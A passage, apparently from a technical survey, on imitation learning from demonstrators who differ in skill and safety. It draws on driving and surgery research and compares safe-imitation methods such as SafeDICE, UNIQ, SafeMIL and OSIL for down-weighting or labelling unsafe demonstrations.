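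Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, tested this belief. They took the names of people in Florida, New York and Texas who held a national competition licence from the Sports Car Club of America in 1971, and compared their official driving records with those of similar drivers who did not race. Heesch and Ng (2017), in *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes*, a review of this research, give the details. There were 447 race drivers, only four of them women, with an average age of about 35, and 1,053 comparison drivers. The race drivers had higher rates in every row of the table below. The p-values give the chance of a difference at least that large if the two groups were really alike:

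| | Florida | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison drivers per race driver | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Matched on age, sex and | race | licence type | area |
| Years of records | 1966–72 | 1965–72 | 1967–72 |
| Crashes | p = 0.02 | p = 0.001 | p > 0.10 |
| Speeding offences | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Other moving offences | p > 0.10 | p > 0.10 | p > 0.10 |
| Non-moving offences | not significant | p = 0.002 | not significant |

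In *Driver behavior*, Evans (2004) compared race drivers' rates with the matching rates for comparison drivers. The race drivers' rates were higher in all twelve comparisons, and considerably higher in most. The evidence is strongest for speeding. For crashes, it is good in two states and weak in Texas.

The rates are per year, and the race drivers reported driving more. Williams and O'Neill had mileage for some of the New York drivers. Mileage did not explain the whole difference there, but they thought the data too limited to settle the matter. The study also can't show that racing makes people drive dangerously, because most of the offences came before the date of the licence list and people who like risk may be drawn to racing. Evans thought it possible, though improbable, that the race drivers would have crashed even more without their extra skill.

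For choosing demonstrators, the mileage problem is more serious than self-selection. An engineer who picks skilled drivers gets their habits whether skill caused those habits or a taste for speed caused both. But a clone learns how people act at each junction, not how much they drive, so if the race drivers crashed more only because they drove further, copying them would be no more dangerous than copying anyone else.

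There is little later research on motor sport. Heesch and Ng found only six studies, including the one by Williams and O'Neill, and several of these grouped spectators with competitors. The studies linked motor sport to speeding and to a more tolerant attitude towards it, but left the link with crashes unclear. In one survey of 478 Australian drivers, being a motor-racing fan was linked to self-reported speeding only indirectly, through a more favourable attitude to speeding, once the researchers allowed for age, education and thrill-seeking.

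A larger survey came closer to separating mileage from risk. *Association Between Advanced Driver Training, Involvement in Four-Wheeled Motor Sport, and Crashes* (2018), commissioned by the Australian Institute of Motor Sport Safety (AIMSS), summarises the answers of 5,413 Australians, 3,050 of whom had taken part in motor sport. Among people who drove at least 20,000 km a year, 18% to 19% had crashed in the past five years, whether they raced, had taken advanced training or had done neither. Racing also made no significant difference among those who drove less than 10,000 km. Among those who drove between 10,000 and 20,000 km, motor-sport participants crashed more often than members of an online survey panel but not more often than members of a motoring club.

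This is a reason to doubt that race drivers are much more dangerous per kilometre, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. The respondents reported their own crashes, and nobody asked who was at fault. They were a less select group than holders of a national competition licence. According to Heesch and Ng's full survey report, *Associations between advanced driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and collisions* (2017), only 53% had trained for a motor-sport licence. Neither study found that racers crash less than other people, which would have to be true to justify selecting demonstrators for skill.

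Advanced driving courses are a more direct test because they try to improve the skills of people who already drive. Heesch and Ng's review concludes that technical skills courses for licensed drivers do not improve road safety and may harm it. Limited evidence supports courses that teach people to anticipate hazards and recognise the limits of their own ability.

### What a driver can do and what a driver does

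Road-safety researchers explain these results by separating skill from style. Evans calls skill "driver performance", meaning what a driver can do, and style "driver behaviour", meaning what the driver actually does. Performance includes reaction time and car control, while behaviour includes the choice of speed. *Over-speeding trend across self-reported driving aberrant behaviors* makes the same distinction, and lists speed, following distance, and habitual attentiveness and assertiveness as parts of style.

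Evans argues that the distinction matters because ordinary driving is self-paced, meaning that drivers set the difficulty of their own task. A driver who gains skill can use it to drive faster, overtake in smaller gaps or talk on the phone. The margin for error then stays the same or shrinks.

Age differences in crash rates give some support to this account. Evans's earlier chapter reports that younger drivers have markedly better eyesight and reaction times than older ones, yet the rate of severe crashes per unit of distance is about six times as high at 20 as at 40. Experience complicates the comparison, since 20-year-olds have had little of it. But *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers* cites earlier research in which young drivers' errors fell quickly with experience while the violations they reported rose. An expertise score based mostly on errors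 would therefore improve while the drivers were picking up habits that a policy should not copy.

Skill and safety tend to go together when somebody else sets the task's difficulty. Evans describes a study of bus and streetcar drivers in Helsinki from 1947 to 1973, in which crash rates were strongly correlated with performance test results. These drivers had a schedule to keep, so they could not use their skill to go faster. Two later studies of bus drivers give weaker support. One in Calgary found fewer crashes among drivers who processed information better, and a British one found a difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant.

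### Surgeons on video

The best-known evidence that skilled people can be safer comes from surgery. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The average ratings ran from 2.6 to 4.8. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared them with the outcomes of 10,343 patients, adjusting complication rates for how risky the patients were:

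| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Second operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

In this study, the fastest surgeons were also the safest. Each quarter of the sample contains only five surgeons, who chose their own videos, but the difference in complications is large. A letter to the journal, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that the finding might not hold for operations with a less standard technique.

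Research on the sleeve gastrectomy, a related and easier operation, suggests that the objection was fair. Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, found that surgeons' skill ratings on the bypass did not predict how their sleeve patients fared. Complication rates were 5.7% for the highest-rated quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the lowest-rated quarter. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, rated 25 surgeons on the sleeve operation itself. Higher skill ratings went with more overall complications (a correlation of 0.21), but with so few surgeons the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.56. The highest-rated surgeons did have fewer second operations (0.24% against 0.92%) and less bleeding.

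So the correlation can be positive or negative, and it can change between two operations by the same people. A reasonable first guess at the sign can be based on who sets the difficulty. An operator who moves a robot arm through a fixed task resembles the Helsinki bus drivers, while someone driving home or working through a day's email resembles the ordinary driver. Anyone who selects demonstrators by skill would need to check this guess on their own data.

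### What selecting for skill does to average hazard

A short calculation shows how much depends on the sign. Let $S$ be a demonstrator's skill and $H$ their hazard, meaning their tendency to act unsafely. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. The average hazard of people with skill $S$ is then $rS$. If an engineer keeps only the most skilled fraction $q$ of people, the average skill of those who remain is

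$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid S>c]=\frac{\varphi(c)}{q},$$

where $c$ is the cut-off and $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the standard bell curve there. For the top 20%, $c$ is 0.84 and $\varphi(c)$ is 0.28, so average skill is 0.28/0.2 = 1.40 and average hazard rises by $1.40\,r$. Dropping only the bottom 20% leaves 80% of people, with an average skill of 0.28/0.8 = 0.35, so average hazard rises by $0.35\,r$.

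To turn this into events, suppose also that each extra standard deviation of hazard doubles a person's rate of unsafe acts:

| Correlation $r$ | Top 20%: change in average hazard | Top 20%: change in unsafe acts | Bottom 20% dropped: change in average hazard | Bottom 20% dropped: change in unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.42 | −27% | −0.11 | −8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +0.42 | +32% | +0.11 | +7% |
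| 0.6 | +0.84 | +68% | +0.21 | +12% |

Selecting strictly for skill also raises the share of the most hazardous demonstrators. With $r=0.3$, people from the most hazardous tenth of the whole group make up about 19% of the most skilled fifth.

Dropping the bottom 20% is the safer choice when nobody knows whether the correlation between skill and hazard is positive or negative. If it is positive, this choice raises average hazard only a quarter as much, and it still removes the weakest demonstrators. An imprecise skill score makes both changes in average hazard smaller. They are half as large if the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true skill and its errors are unrelated to hazard.

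Estimating $r$ takes more demonstrators than many robotics datasets have. With 20 demonstrators, an estimate near zero has a standard error of about 0.22, so a true correlation of 0.3 would often be indistinguishable from zero. About 45 demonstrators would reduce the standard error to 0.15. Estimating $r$ also requires measuring each demonstrator's hazard separately from their skill, which recordings without safety labels don't allow.

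### More scores, but no axis marked safety

One fix is to give each demonstrator several scores instead of one, so that skill and caution can vary separately. Some crowd-worker models already do this, as does ILEED when it lets expertise vary by state. Separate scores would remove the worst error in the opening example, because a driver could score well on car control and badly at stop signs.

The difficulty is in reading the numbers. ILEED computes expertise from the dot product of a state's embedding $f(s)$ and a demonstrator's embedding $\omega_i$. If $R$ is any rotation, then

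$$\big(Rf(s)\big)\cdot\big(R\omega_i\big)=f(s)\cdot\omega_i.$$

Turning both sets of numbers together changes every number but none of the model's predictions. The table shows this for Greta, who controls a car superbly but rolls through stop signs, and Hugo, who is less skilled but stops:

| | Original axes | After an eighth of a turn clockwise | After a quarter turn anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
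| Icy bend | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Stop sign | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) |
| Greta | (3, −2) | (0.71, −3.54) | (2, 3) |
| Hugo | (1, 2) | (2.12, 0.71) | (−2, 1) |

In all three versions, Greta's expertise is 0.95 on the icy bend and 0.12 at the stop sign, and Hugo's is 0.73 on the bend and 0.88 at the sign. On the original axes, Greta has the higher first number and Hugo the higher second number. Hugo has the higher value for both numbers after the clockwise turn, and Greta has the higher value for both after the anticlockwise turn. All three versions fit the recordings equally well, so which one the program outputs may depend on its random starting values. An engineer who assumed that the second number measured caution would prefer Hugo in the first two versions and Greta in the third.

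Besides rotating the demonstrators' numbers, the program can also stretch and skew them, provided it makes the opposite change to the states' numbers. A suitable skew can make any two of the demonstrators' numbers uncorrelated, or correlated in either direction. The correlation between two unlabelled axes therefore can't stand in for $r$, and a model with several dimensions doesn't show whether selecting for skill would make the policy more or less safe.

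Statistical methods can choose one set of axes. Principal component analysis orders the axes by how much people vary along them, but the first will often be speed or type of route. Independent component analysis searches for axes that vary independently of each other, and it can find a unique set if at most one of them follows a bell curve. But when skill and hazard are correlated, they aren't independent, so this method would search for the wrong axes. Neither method identifies which axis, if any, concerns safety, or which end of it is dangerous.

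That has to come from outside the recordings, and the simplest source is a rule. If the traffic code requires drivers to stop, the engineer can look up Greta's expertise at stop signs directly, and it is 0.12 however the axes are turned. This works only if the model has inferred that stopping is the good action, and only for dangers covered by a rule. Breaking rules also isn't the same as causing harm. The AIMSS survey found no correlation between the number of driving offences people reported and whether they had crashed.

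An engineer can use outcomes instead of a rule to find a direction. Given crash records for some of the drivers, the engineer can fit weights $v$ so that $v\cdot\omega_i$ best predicts crashes. Rotating the axes rotates $v$ too, so the predictions stay the same. But the direction depends on the outcome chosen. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* reports that, a year after a gastric bypass, patients of the highest-rated surgeons had lost no more weight than patients of the lowest-rated ones, and their diabetes had resolved less often (72.8% of cases against 78.8%). A direction fitted to early complications would favour different surgeons from one fitted to diabetes. Another problem with using crashes is that most drivers have none on record.

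With a labelled sample of recordings, the engineer can instead fit $v$ to the labels. This avoids waiting for a crash, and the labels can cover dangers that no rule mentions, such as following a lorry too closely in fog. The sample has to include skilled drivers with bad habits as well as clumsy drivers with good ones. If every unsafe example came from a poor driver, the fitted direction could be skill again, and Greta would pass.

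## What a small set of labelled examples adds

Organisations receive some unsafe recordings without searching for them. For example, cars that crash leave footage, and users report offensive chatbot replies. Jang, Kim and colleagues asked in *SafeDICE* (2023) whether such examples are enough to learn safe behaviour. In their setting, the engineer has a few trajectories known to be unsafe and a large unlabelled pool of safe and unsafe ones, but no trajectories labelled as safe and no record of who the demonstrators were.

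### Subtracting the unsafe part

Let $\eta$ be the unsafe share of the pool, and let each $d(s,a)$ be how often a state–action pair occurs in a set of trajectories. Then $d_{\text{pool}}=(1-\eta)\,d_{\text{safe}}+\eta\,d_{\text{unsafe}}$, and rearranging gives

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_{\text{pool}}-\eta\,d_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\eta}.$$

The pool gives the overall rate of a behaviour and the labelled examples give the unsafe demonstrators' rate, so an engineer who knows $\eta$, the unsafe share of the pool, can calculate the safe demonstrators' rate without any safe labels. Of the original hundred drivers, twenty habitually roll through 60% of stop signs and eighty roll through 2%, so the pooled rate is 13.6% and $\eta$ is 0.2. If the labelled trajectories come from the habitual drivers, the calculated safe rate is (0.136 − 0.2 × 0.60)/0.8 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of the other eighty.

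The answer depends on knowing $\eta$:

| Assumed unsafe share | Estimated safe rolling rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6% |
| 0.10 | 8.4% |
| 0.15 | 5.4% |
| 0.20 (correct) | 2.0% |
| 0.22 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | −1.9% |

Setting $\eta$ too low leaves part of the habit in the policy, while setting it much too high gives a negative probability, which reveals the mistake. Jang and colleagues therefore choose the largest $\eta$ that makes no probability negative, which is the smallest ratio $d_{\text{pool}}/d_{\text{unsafe}}$ over all state–action pairs. At the stop sign this is 0.136/0.60 = 0.227, and the resulting policy never rolls through.

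The rule works well if some action is common in unsafe behaviour and very rare in safe behaviour. Suppose one state–action pair is at most $\epsilon$ times as frequent in safe behaviour as in unsafe behaviour. Jang and colleagues state that the estimate of safe behaviour is then wrong by at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, measured by the largest difference between the estimated and true probabilities of any set of pairs. Their proof has a sign error, and the correct bound is $\epsilon$, which is nearly the same when $\epsilon$ is small. In the example, $\epsilon$ is 0.033 and the actual error is 0.02.

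With real recordings, though, a program has to estimate every ratio and pick the smallest, so one bad estimate can spoil the result. If a single ratio were estimated at 0.10, the policy would roll through 8.4% of signs. The right $\eta$ also depends on what the labels describe. If the labelled examples are short clips that all show a rolling stop, $\eta$ should be 13.6%, the share of such clips in the pool, rather than 20%, the share of drivers who have the habit.

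Subtraction doesn't need a safe majority, but without one its estimate is more sensitive to errors. Suppose eighty drivers roll through 90% of signs and twenty roll through 2%, so the pooled rate is 72.4%. With $\eta=0.80$ the formula again gives 2%, but with $\eta=0.75$ it gives 19.6%. Dividing by $1-\eta=0.20$ multiplies errors by five. Even if the engineer knows $\eta$ exactly, 50 labelled approaches by habitual drivers would leave a standard error of about 17 percentage points on the safe rate, compared with 1.7 points in the original example. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 3,600 labelled approaches.

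### Two early methods

SafeDICE turns the subtraction into weights for cloning. It trains a classifier to tell labelled unsafe pairs from pool pairs, and the classifier's output gives the ratio of their frequencies. With $\eta=0.2$, each rolling stop in the pool counts as 0.15 of an example and each full stop as 1.13. A further step adjusts the weights so that they favour states a single policy could reach. Results on a simulated walking robot were worse without this step.

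On the walker, with 10 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled trajectories, cloning broke the safety limit in 22% of runs, while SafeDICE broke it in none and lost no reward. Violations fell less on two other robots, from 48% to 34% on a pole-balancing task with 80 labels and from 38% to 24% on a four-legged robot with 50. These pools suited the method because they came from only two trained policies, one safe and one unsafe.

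Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) objected in *UNIQ* that what remains after subtraction may still not be worth imitating. Their method instead moves the policy away from the unsafe examples. It learns a reward that is low for unsafe behaviour and a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. They prove that this maximises a statistical distance between the policy and the unsafe demonstrators. Distance alone would be a poor goal, because a car that never moves is also very different from one that rolls through stop signs. UNIQ therefore extracts the final policy by weighted cloning of the pool, which favours actions that demonstrators actually took.

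Hoang and colleagues tested pools in which 50%, 80% or 94% of the trajectories came from an unsafe policy. In the tasks below, a simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each entry gives safety cost, then reward:

| Task and unsafe share | Cloning | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, 50% | 42.7, 26.8 | 36.3, 26.6 | 23.5, 20.7 |
| Goals, 94% | 51.0, 27.1 | 50.7, 27.1 | 40.6, 26.4 |
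| Buttons, 50% | 92.9, 25.9 | 66.5, 23.0 | 12.2, 8.8 |
| Buttons, 94% | 130.9, 30.6 | 128.6, 30.3 | 55.5, 14.9 |

At 94%, SafeDICE did hardly better than cloning, as expected given how fragile subtraction is. UNIQ was safer throughout, but at 94% it still exceeded the cost limit of 25 on both tasks. It also gave up a lot of reward on the button task, earning 8.8 with half the pool unsafe. The safe demonstrators earned 15.6 at a cost of 24.4, just within the limit, so some of that loss was unnecessary.

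### Finding the dangerous step

A label on a whole trajectory leaves open which step was dangerous. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, treat this as multiple instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of examples and the program has to work out what distinguishes the groups. SafeMIL learns a cost $\hat c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for every state–action pair. To train it, the program draws a bag $B_n$ of $K$ labelled unsafe trajectories and a bag $B_u$ of $K$ trajectories from the pool, and scores each bag by its average total cost:

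$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

The discount $\gamma$, set to 0.99, gives later steps slightly less weight. Training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)}}{e^{\text{Score}(B_n)}+e^{\text{Score}(B_u)}},$$

which pushes the unsafe bag's score above the pool bag's. One trajectory from the pool might well be as unsafe as a labelled one, so comparing single trajectories would often teach the program the wrong thing. With 128 in each bag, the pool's average almost always includes some safe behaviour. To save computation, the bags actually contain segments of five or ten steps. The program then clones the pool, giving trajectories with a high estimated cost much less weight.

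The tests used 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled trajectories on six simulated tasks. Three were robots rewarded for running or swimming fast but penalised for breaking a speed limit, and three were navigation tasks with hazards. In the table, a cost of 0 and a reward of 1 match a reference policy that trained on the true costs and rewards. Each entry gives cost, then reward:

| Task | Cloning | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
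|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7, 0.97 | 6.9, 0.97 | 1.2, 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8, 0.87 | 142.6, 0.88 | 10.2, 0.87 |
| Ant | 38.5, 1.00 | 41.0, 1.01 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| Circling | 83.4, 1.08 | 65.4, 1.04 | 39.2, 0.94 |
| Goals | 10.3, 1.70 | 11.1, 1.75 | 5.6, 1.46 |
| Buttons | −10.7, 1.02 | −11.1, 1.08 | −10.3, 0.95 |

SafeMIL had the lowest safety cost of the five methods tested on four of the six tasks, and its reward stayed close to the reference policy's or above it. On the circling task, a method that learns from comparisons between single trajectories was far safer, with a cost of 4.8 and a reward of 0.88. SafeMIL also had bad runs that the averages don't show. On the goal task, the cost of its worst fifth of runs was 40.7 higher than the reference policy's.

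The same three researchers took a different approach in a method published three months later. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, also learn a cost for each pair, but then estimate $Q_c(s,a)$, the total future cost of taking an action and following the policy from there. This matters when the dangerous choice comes before the visible offence, as when a driver reaches a junction too fast to stop. The policy minimises

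$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],$$

where $s_0$ is a starting state. The first term is ordinary cloning of the whole pool, which preserves its high reward, and the second penalises expected danger. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the policy's actions look more costly than the demonstrators' and falls when they look less so.

OSIL also drops the assumption that each trajectory is either safe or unsafe. Its pools contained trajectories with every degree of cost, as recordings of real drivers would, and on most of these tasks SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning. Burnwal and colleagues report that with 50 labelled trajectories on the same six tasks, OSIL's cost was lower than the best rival's by a factor of nearly 2.8 on average, without a loss of reward. They did not compare OSIL with SafeMIL. On the goal and button tasks, OSIL got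 less reward than a version of itself given the true costs.

They also varied the labels on the circling task. Safety declined gradually as the number of labelled trajectories fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but OSIL outperformed the other methods at every size. It also did so when 20% of the labelled trajectories were drawn at random from the pool. When the labelled set mixed low-scoring trajectories with dangerous ones, no method learned to be safe on either of the two tasks tested. A trajectory can score badly in many ways, and 50 examples cannot cover all of them as well as the hazards. Labellers should therefore be asked to mark dangerous driving rather than bad driving in general.

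None of these methods uses the demonstrators' identities, although doing so would make each label more informative. In the original example, 88% of drivers seen rolling through one sign have the habit, so a label on one drive is also strong evidence about that driver's other drives.

### Labels of quality

Robotics researchers more often label how well a demonstrator performed. L2D, the method in *Learning to Discern*, cuts trajectories into segments and trains a network to rank segments from better demonstrations above those from worse ones. The network also receives each segment's position in the trajectory, because the same movement may be sensible early in a task but a sign of trouble later. L2D grades a new demonstration by how many of its segments resemble those from good demonstrations.

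The main test used the Robomimic recordings of six people fitting a square nut onto a rod. L2D had quality labels for 150 demonstrations and had to choose the best 50 of another 150. When the same six people supplied both sets, 43 of its 50 choices were among the best 50. A policy trained on those choices and the best 50 labelled demonstrations succeeded 66% of the time, the same as with perfect selection. ILEED, which uses no labels, reached 54%, and random selection reached 44%.

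The harder version is more relevant here because everyone in the unlabelled set was new. L2D still chose 39 good demonstrations out of 50, compared with 18 for random selection. The resulting policy succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for random selection and 46% for perfect selection. So quality labels can carry over to people with different styles, at least among six operators doing one task. But half the demonstrations had labels, which is a large share for an organisation with millions of recordings.

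Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, need far fewer labels. They start from a handful of good demonstrations and look for the training examples that would most improve a policy's predictions of them. Their program compares the change each training example would make to the network with the change each good example would make, and scores the training example by its closest match. It then averages these scores over each trajectory. It used 10 successful demonstrations to filter a set of 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin. The resulting policies beat those from earlier selection methods by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on a real robot.

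Both methods would probably keep demonstrations from a skilled driver who rolls through stop signs, because L2D's labels describe how well people did the task and those of Lee and colleagues record whether it succeeded. Both methods could in principle use safety labels instead, but averaging over whole trajectories would dilute a habit that shows in only one decision in a hundred. Lee and colleagues averaged because, when they selected individual state–action pairs, the program kept too many similar moments, such as grasps, and left out much of the rest of the task.

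Quality scores that need no labels can also measure something other than quality. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *CuraEval* that a published score, meant to measure smoothness from the frequencies in a robot arm's movement, does not change when the order of the positions is shuffled. On the square-nut task it ranked demonstrations almost exactly by length (a correlation of 0.999), so the best scores went to the fastest operators. The same score would probably favour drivers who don't stop.

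Xu and colleagues also tested whether selection helps when every demonstration succeeds. Training on the shortest half of the square-nut demonstrations gave a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for the full set. None of the selection rules they tried was significantly better than using all the data, though their results don't rule out a useful gain. They did not test L2D, whose own experiments compared it with random selections of the same size but not with the full dataset.

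### What different labels settle

A trusted label, meaning a judgement from someone the engineer relies on, can apply to anything from a single action to a whole group of people:

| Label | What it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One answer about a two-way split | Which side is safer | Whether the split concerns safety at all |
| Rating of a demonstrator | Whose behaviour is suspect | Which of their actions are unsafe |
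| Unsafe trajectory | Which run contains danger | Which step was dangerous |
| Marked moment | Which action was unsafe in which state | Dangers in states nobody marked |
| Written rule | How to judge every recording it covers | Dangers without a rule |

The expert's answers to LEOS-IL's queries are of the first kind. They take almost no effort to give, but they rely on the unlabelled data to produce the right split.

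Rating demonstrators takes little effort too, since one judgement covers all of a person's recordings, but a few ratings can easily match irrelevant traits by chance. Suppose an engineer has ratings for ten drivers, five safe and five unsafe, and the drivers also differ in 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no traits, each present in half of people at random. Each trait has a 1 in 512 chance of dividing the ten exactly as the ratings do, so about two of the thousand would. The program could not distinguish those traits from the habit. With twenty rated drivers, the expected number of such coincidences falls to 0.002, though real traits often go together, so more drivers would be needed.

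Unsafe trajectories have the same weakness if they all come from similar circumstances. Suppose half of all drivers are hurried and go faster than traffic 80% of the time, while the leisurely half do so 20% of the time. If every labelled trajectory came from a hurried driver with the stop-sign habit, subtraction would still correct the habit, but the policy would also go faster than traffic only 42.5% of the time instead of 50%. Including labelled trajectories from leisurely drivers with the habit would avoid this.

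Marking the unsafe moments in a drive removes most of this ambiguity and lets the engineer keep the rest of the drive. Hoang and colleagues point out that an unsafe trajectory may contain good actions, but they leave extracting them to future work. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on curating simulated demonstrations, lists several recent methods that select frames or action segments instead of whole demonstrations. Marking moments takes time because the labeller has to watch each drive to find them.

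Once someone has written a rule such as "stop at stop signs", a program can check five million approaches as easily as five, provided that the recordings include the car's speed and the position of the sign. The rule also has to define exactly how slow counts as stopped and how to treat a car that a police officer waves through.

### Matching the label to the habit

When most demonstrators share a habit, the engineer needs to know which group to imitate, and almost any trusted label can show this. One correct label is enough if the program has already separated drivers with the habit from careful ones. Ratings or examples of unsafe trajectories also work without a careful majority, as in the trusted-manager guarantee of Steinhardt and colleagues. But the UNIQ experiments suggest that the learned policy will be less safe as careful behaviour becomes rarer in the pool. If every driver has the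 habit, selecting among the recordings can't help, and the engineer needs a rule or new demonstrations.

Rare habits need labels on individual moments, or rules, rather than ratings of whole drivers. In the earlier example of 10,000 drivers, the message readers caused only a small share of the unsafe events, so even perfect ratings of every driver would leave most of those events in the data. Labelling the events themselves would allow all of them to be removed, whoever was driving.

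Someone has to find examples of rare dangerous driving among five million approaches to stop signs, and a labeller who watched 1,000 chosen at random would probably see none. Reviewers can use a rule to search all the recordings for candidates and then check them, and they can find others through incident reports. When a danger has no rule and no reports, such as a driver glancing at a phone but happening not to miss anything on the road, a small labelled sample will rarely contain an example.

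When the more skilled demonstrators tend to have the habit, what the labels measure matters more than how many there are. Quality labels would make the problem worse by steering the engineer towards those demonstrators. In SafeMIL's safety benchmarks, the unsafe trajectories earned more reward than the safe ones on all six tasks. On Ant, where the averages were 2,865 and 1,865, SafeMIL still cut the safety cost almost to the reference level while keeping 95% of the reference reward. Labels that mark danger rather than poor performance can therefore separate dangerous demonstrators from safe ones, even when the dangerous ones score higher.

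### Hazards the labels miss

Labels cover only the hazards that someone thought to include, and correcting one hazard can make another worse. Suppose twenty of the eighty drivers without the stop-sign habit are tailgaters, who follow too closely in half of their recordings, while everyone else does so in 5%. In the full pool, 14% of recordings show too short a gap. After the engineer correctly subtracts the twenty drivers who roll through signs, tailgaters make up a quarter of the remaining drivers instead of a fifth, and the share of recordings with too short a gap rises to 16.3%. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge in *OSIL* that a policy may fail to avoid any behaviour missing from the labelled set.

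Relying on crashes and complaints for unsafe examples also leaves gaps. An organisation that did so would collect good examples of the habits that often cause visible damage, but almost none of the others. Crash footage, for example, will contain few rolling stops, because nearly all rolling stops end without harm.

Labellers may also share the habit. If 80% of people regard a rolling stop as normal driving, a majority of five randomly chosen labellers would call it unsafe only 6% of the time, and a larger panel would do so even less often. OSIL's test with 20% wrong labels doesn't address this, because those errors were random and the remaining labels still identified the hazard. If all the labellers overlook a hazard, none of the labels will identify it. Burnwal and colleagues warn that their method can absorb the biases of the people who choose the examples, and they suggest regulatory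 oversight of that choice. Using labellers from elsewhere, or a rule such as the traffic code, would address rolling stops more directly.

The benchmarks are very different from human habits. The demonstrators in the tests of SafeDICE, UNIQ, SafeMIL and OSIL were trained programs, and a simulator measured how unsafe they were by adding up penalties. The researchers used those penalties to choose the labelled trajectories, so the labels were always right, except for the errors deliberately introduced in OSIL's tests. They also chose clear cases. In SafeMIL's data, an unsafe trajectory's total penalty was between 7 and 27 times that of a safe one, and a robot that broke the speed limit could be penalised at many successive steps. By contrast, a habitual driver who passes ten stop signs makes about six unsafe decisions, in a drive that may otherwise be better than average.

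## Removing, down-weighting or labelling a suspect demonstrator's data

After using a count, a model or a set of labels to identify the twenty drivers who habitually roll through stop signs, the engineer must decide what to do with their recordings, most of which show good driving. The engineer can delete all of this data, delete or down-weight only part of it, or keep all of it and train the policy with labels that mark which recordings are suspect.

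### Weights and markers

Deletion and down-weighting are both kinds of weighted cloning. The engineer gives each recorded pair a weight $w_i(s,a)$ of zero or more and minimises

$$L_w(\pi)=-\frac{\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} w_i(s,a)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} w_i(s,a)}.$$

Equal weights give ordinary cloning, and a weight of zero deletes the pair. In each state, a flexible policy now matches the weighted frequencies instead of the raw ones. If the twenty habitual drivers all have weight $w$ and the other eighty have weight 1, the clone's rate of rolling through is

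$$\frac{0.8\times 0.02+0.2\,w\times 0.60}{0.8+0.2\,w}.$$

Halving the twenty drivers' weight lowers the rate from 13.6% to 8.4%, which removes less than half of the habit's effect. To reach 4%, twice the careful drivers' rate, the weight has to fall to about one seventh of its original value. A moderate weight makes sense mainly when the flag may well be false.

Conditional cloning keeps every recording at full weight but adds a marker $z_i$ to the policy's input:

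$$L_c(\pi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi(a\mid s,z_i).$$

The marker might be "good" for the eighty drivers and "suspect" for the twenty, and the engineer fixes it at "good" when the car is in use. A flexible policy then matches only the good drivers' frequencies and rolls through 2% of signs, as it would if the engineer had dropped the suspect drivers' data. Keeping that data may still help, because one network can learn to recognise junctions and control the car from all hundred drivers, and needs the marker only where the two groups behave differently. The marker can also be a number for each driver, so that the engineer can wait until after training to decide whom to imitate.

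The table compares these options on ordinary roads and on the industrial road where only habitual drivers supplied recordings:

| Treatment | Ordinary stop-sign recordings kept | Rolls through, ordinary roads | Rolls through, industrial road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.6% | 60% |
| Halve the twenty drivers' weight | 100% | 8.4% | 60% |
| Cut their weight to a tenth | 100% | 3.4% | 60% |
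| Drop the twenty drivers | 80% | 2.0% | No recordings left |
| Drop only their rolling stops | 88% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Drop everyone's rolling stops | 86.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Mark the twenty, set the marker to "good" | 100% | 2.0% | No "good" recordings |

Down-weighting the suspect drivers has no effect on the industrial road, because every recording there has the same weight and the weights cancel. If their data is removed, the policy must extrapolate from other roads. A policy trained on labelled data must also extrapolate, and it could easily go wrong, because the label never varied on the industrial road and so training didn't teach the network to use it there.

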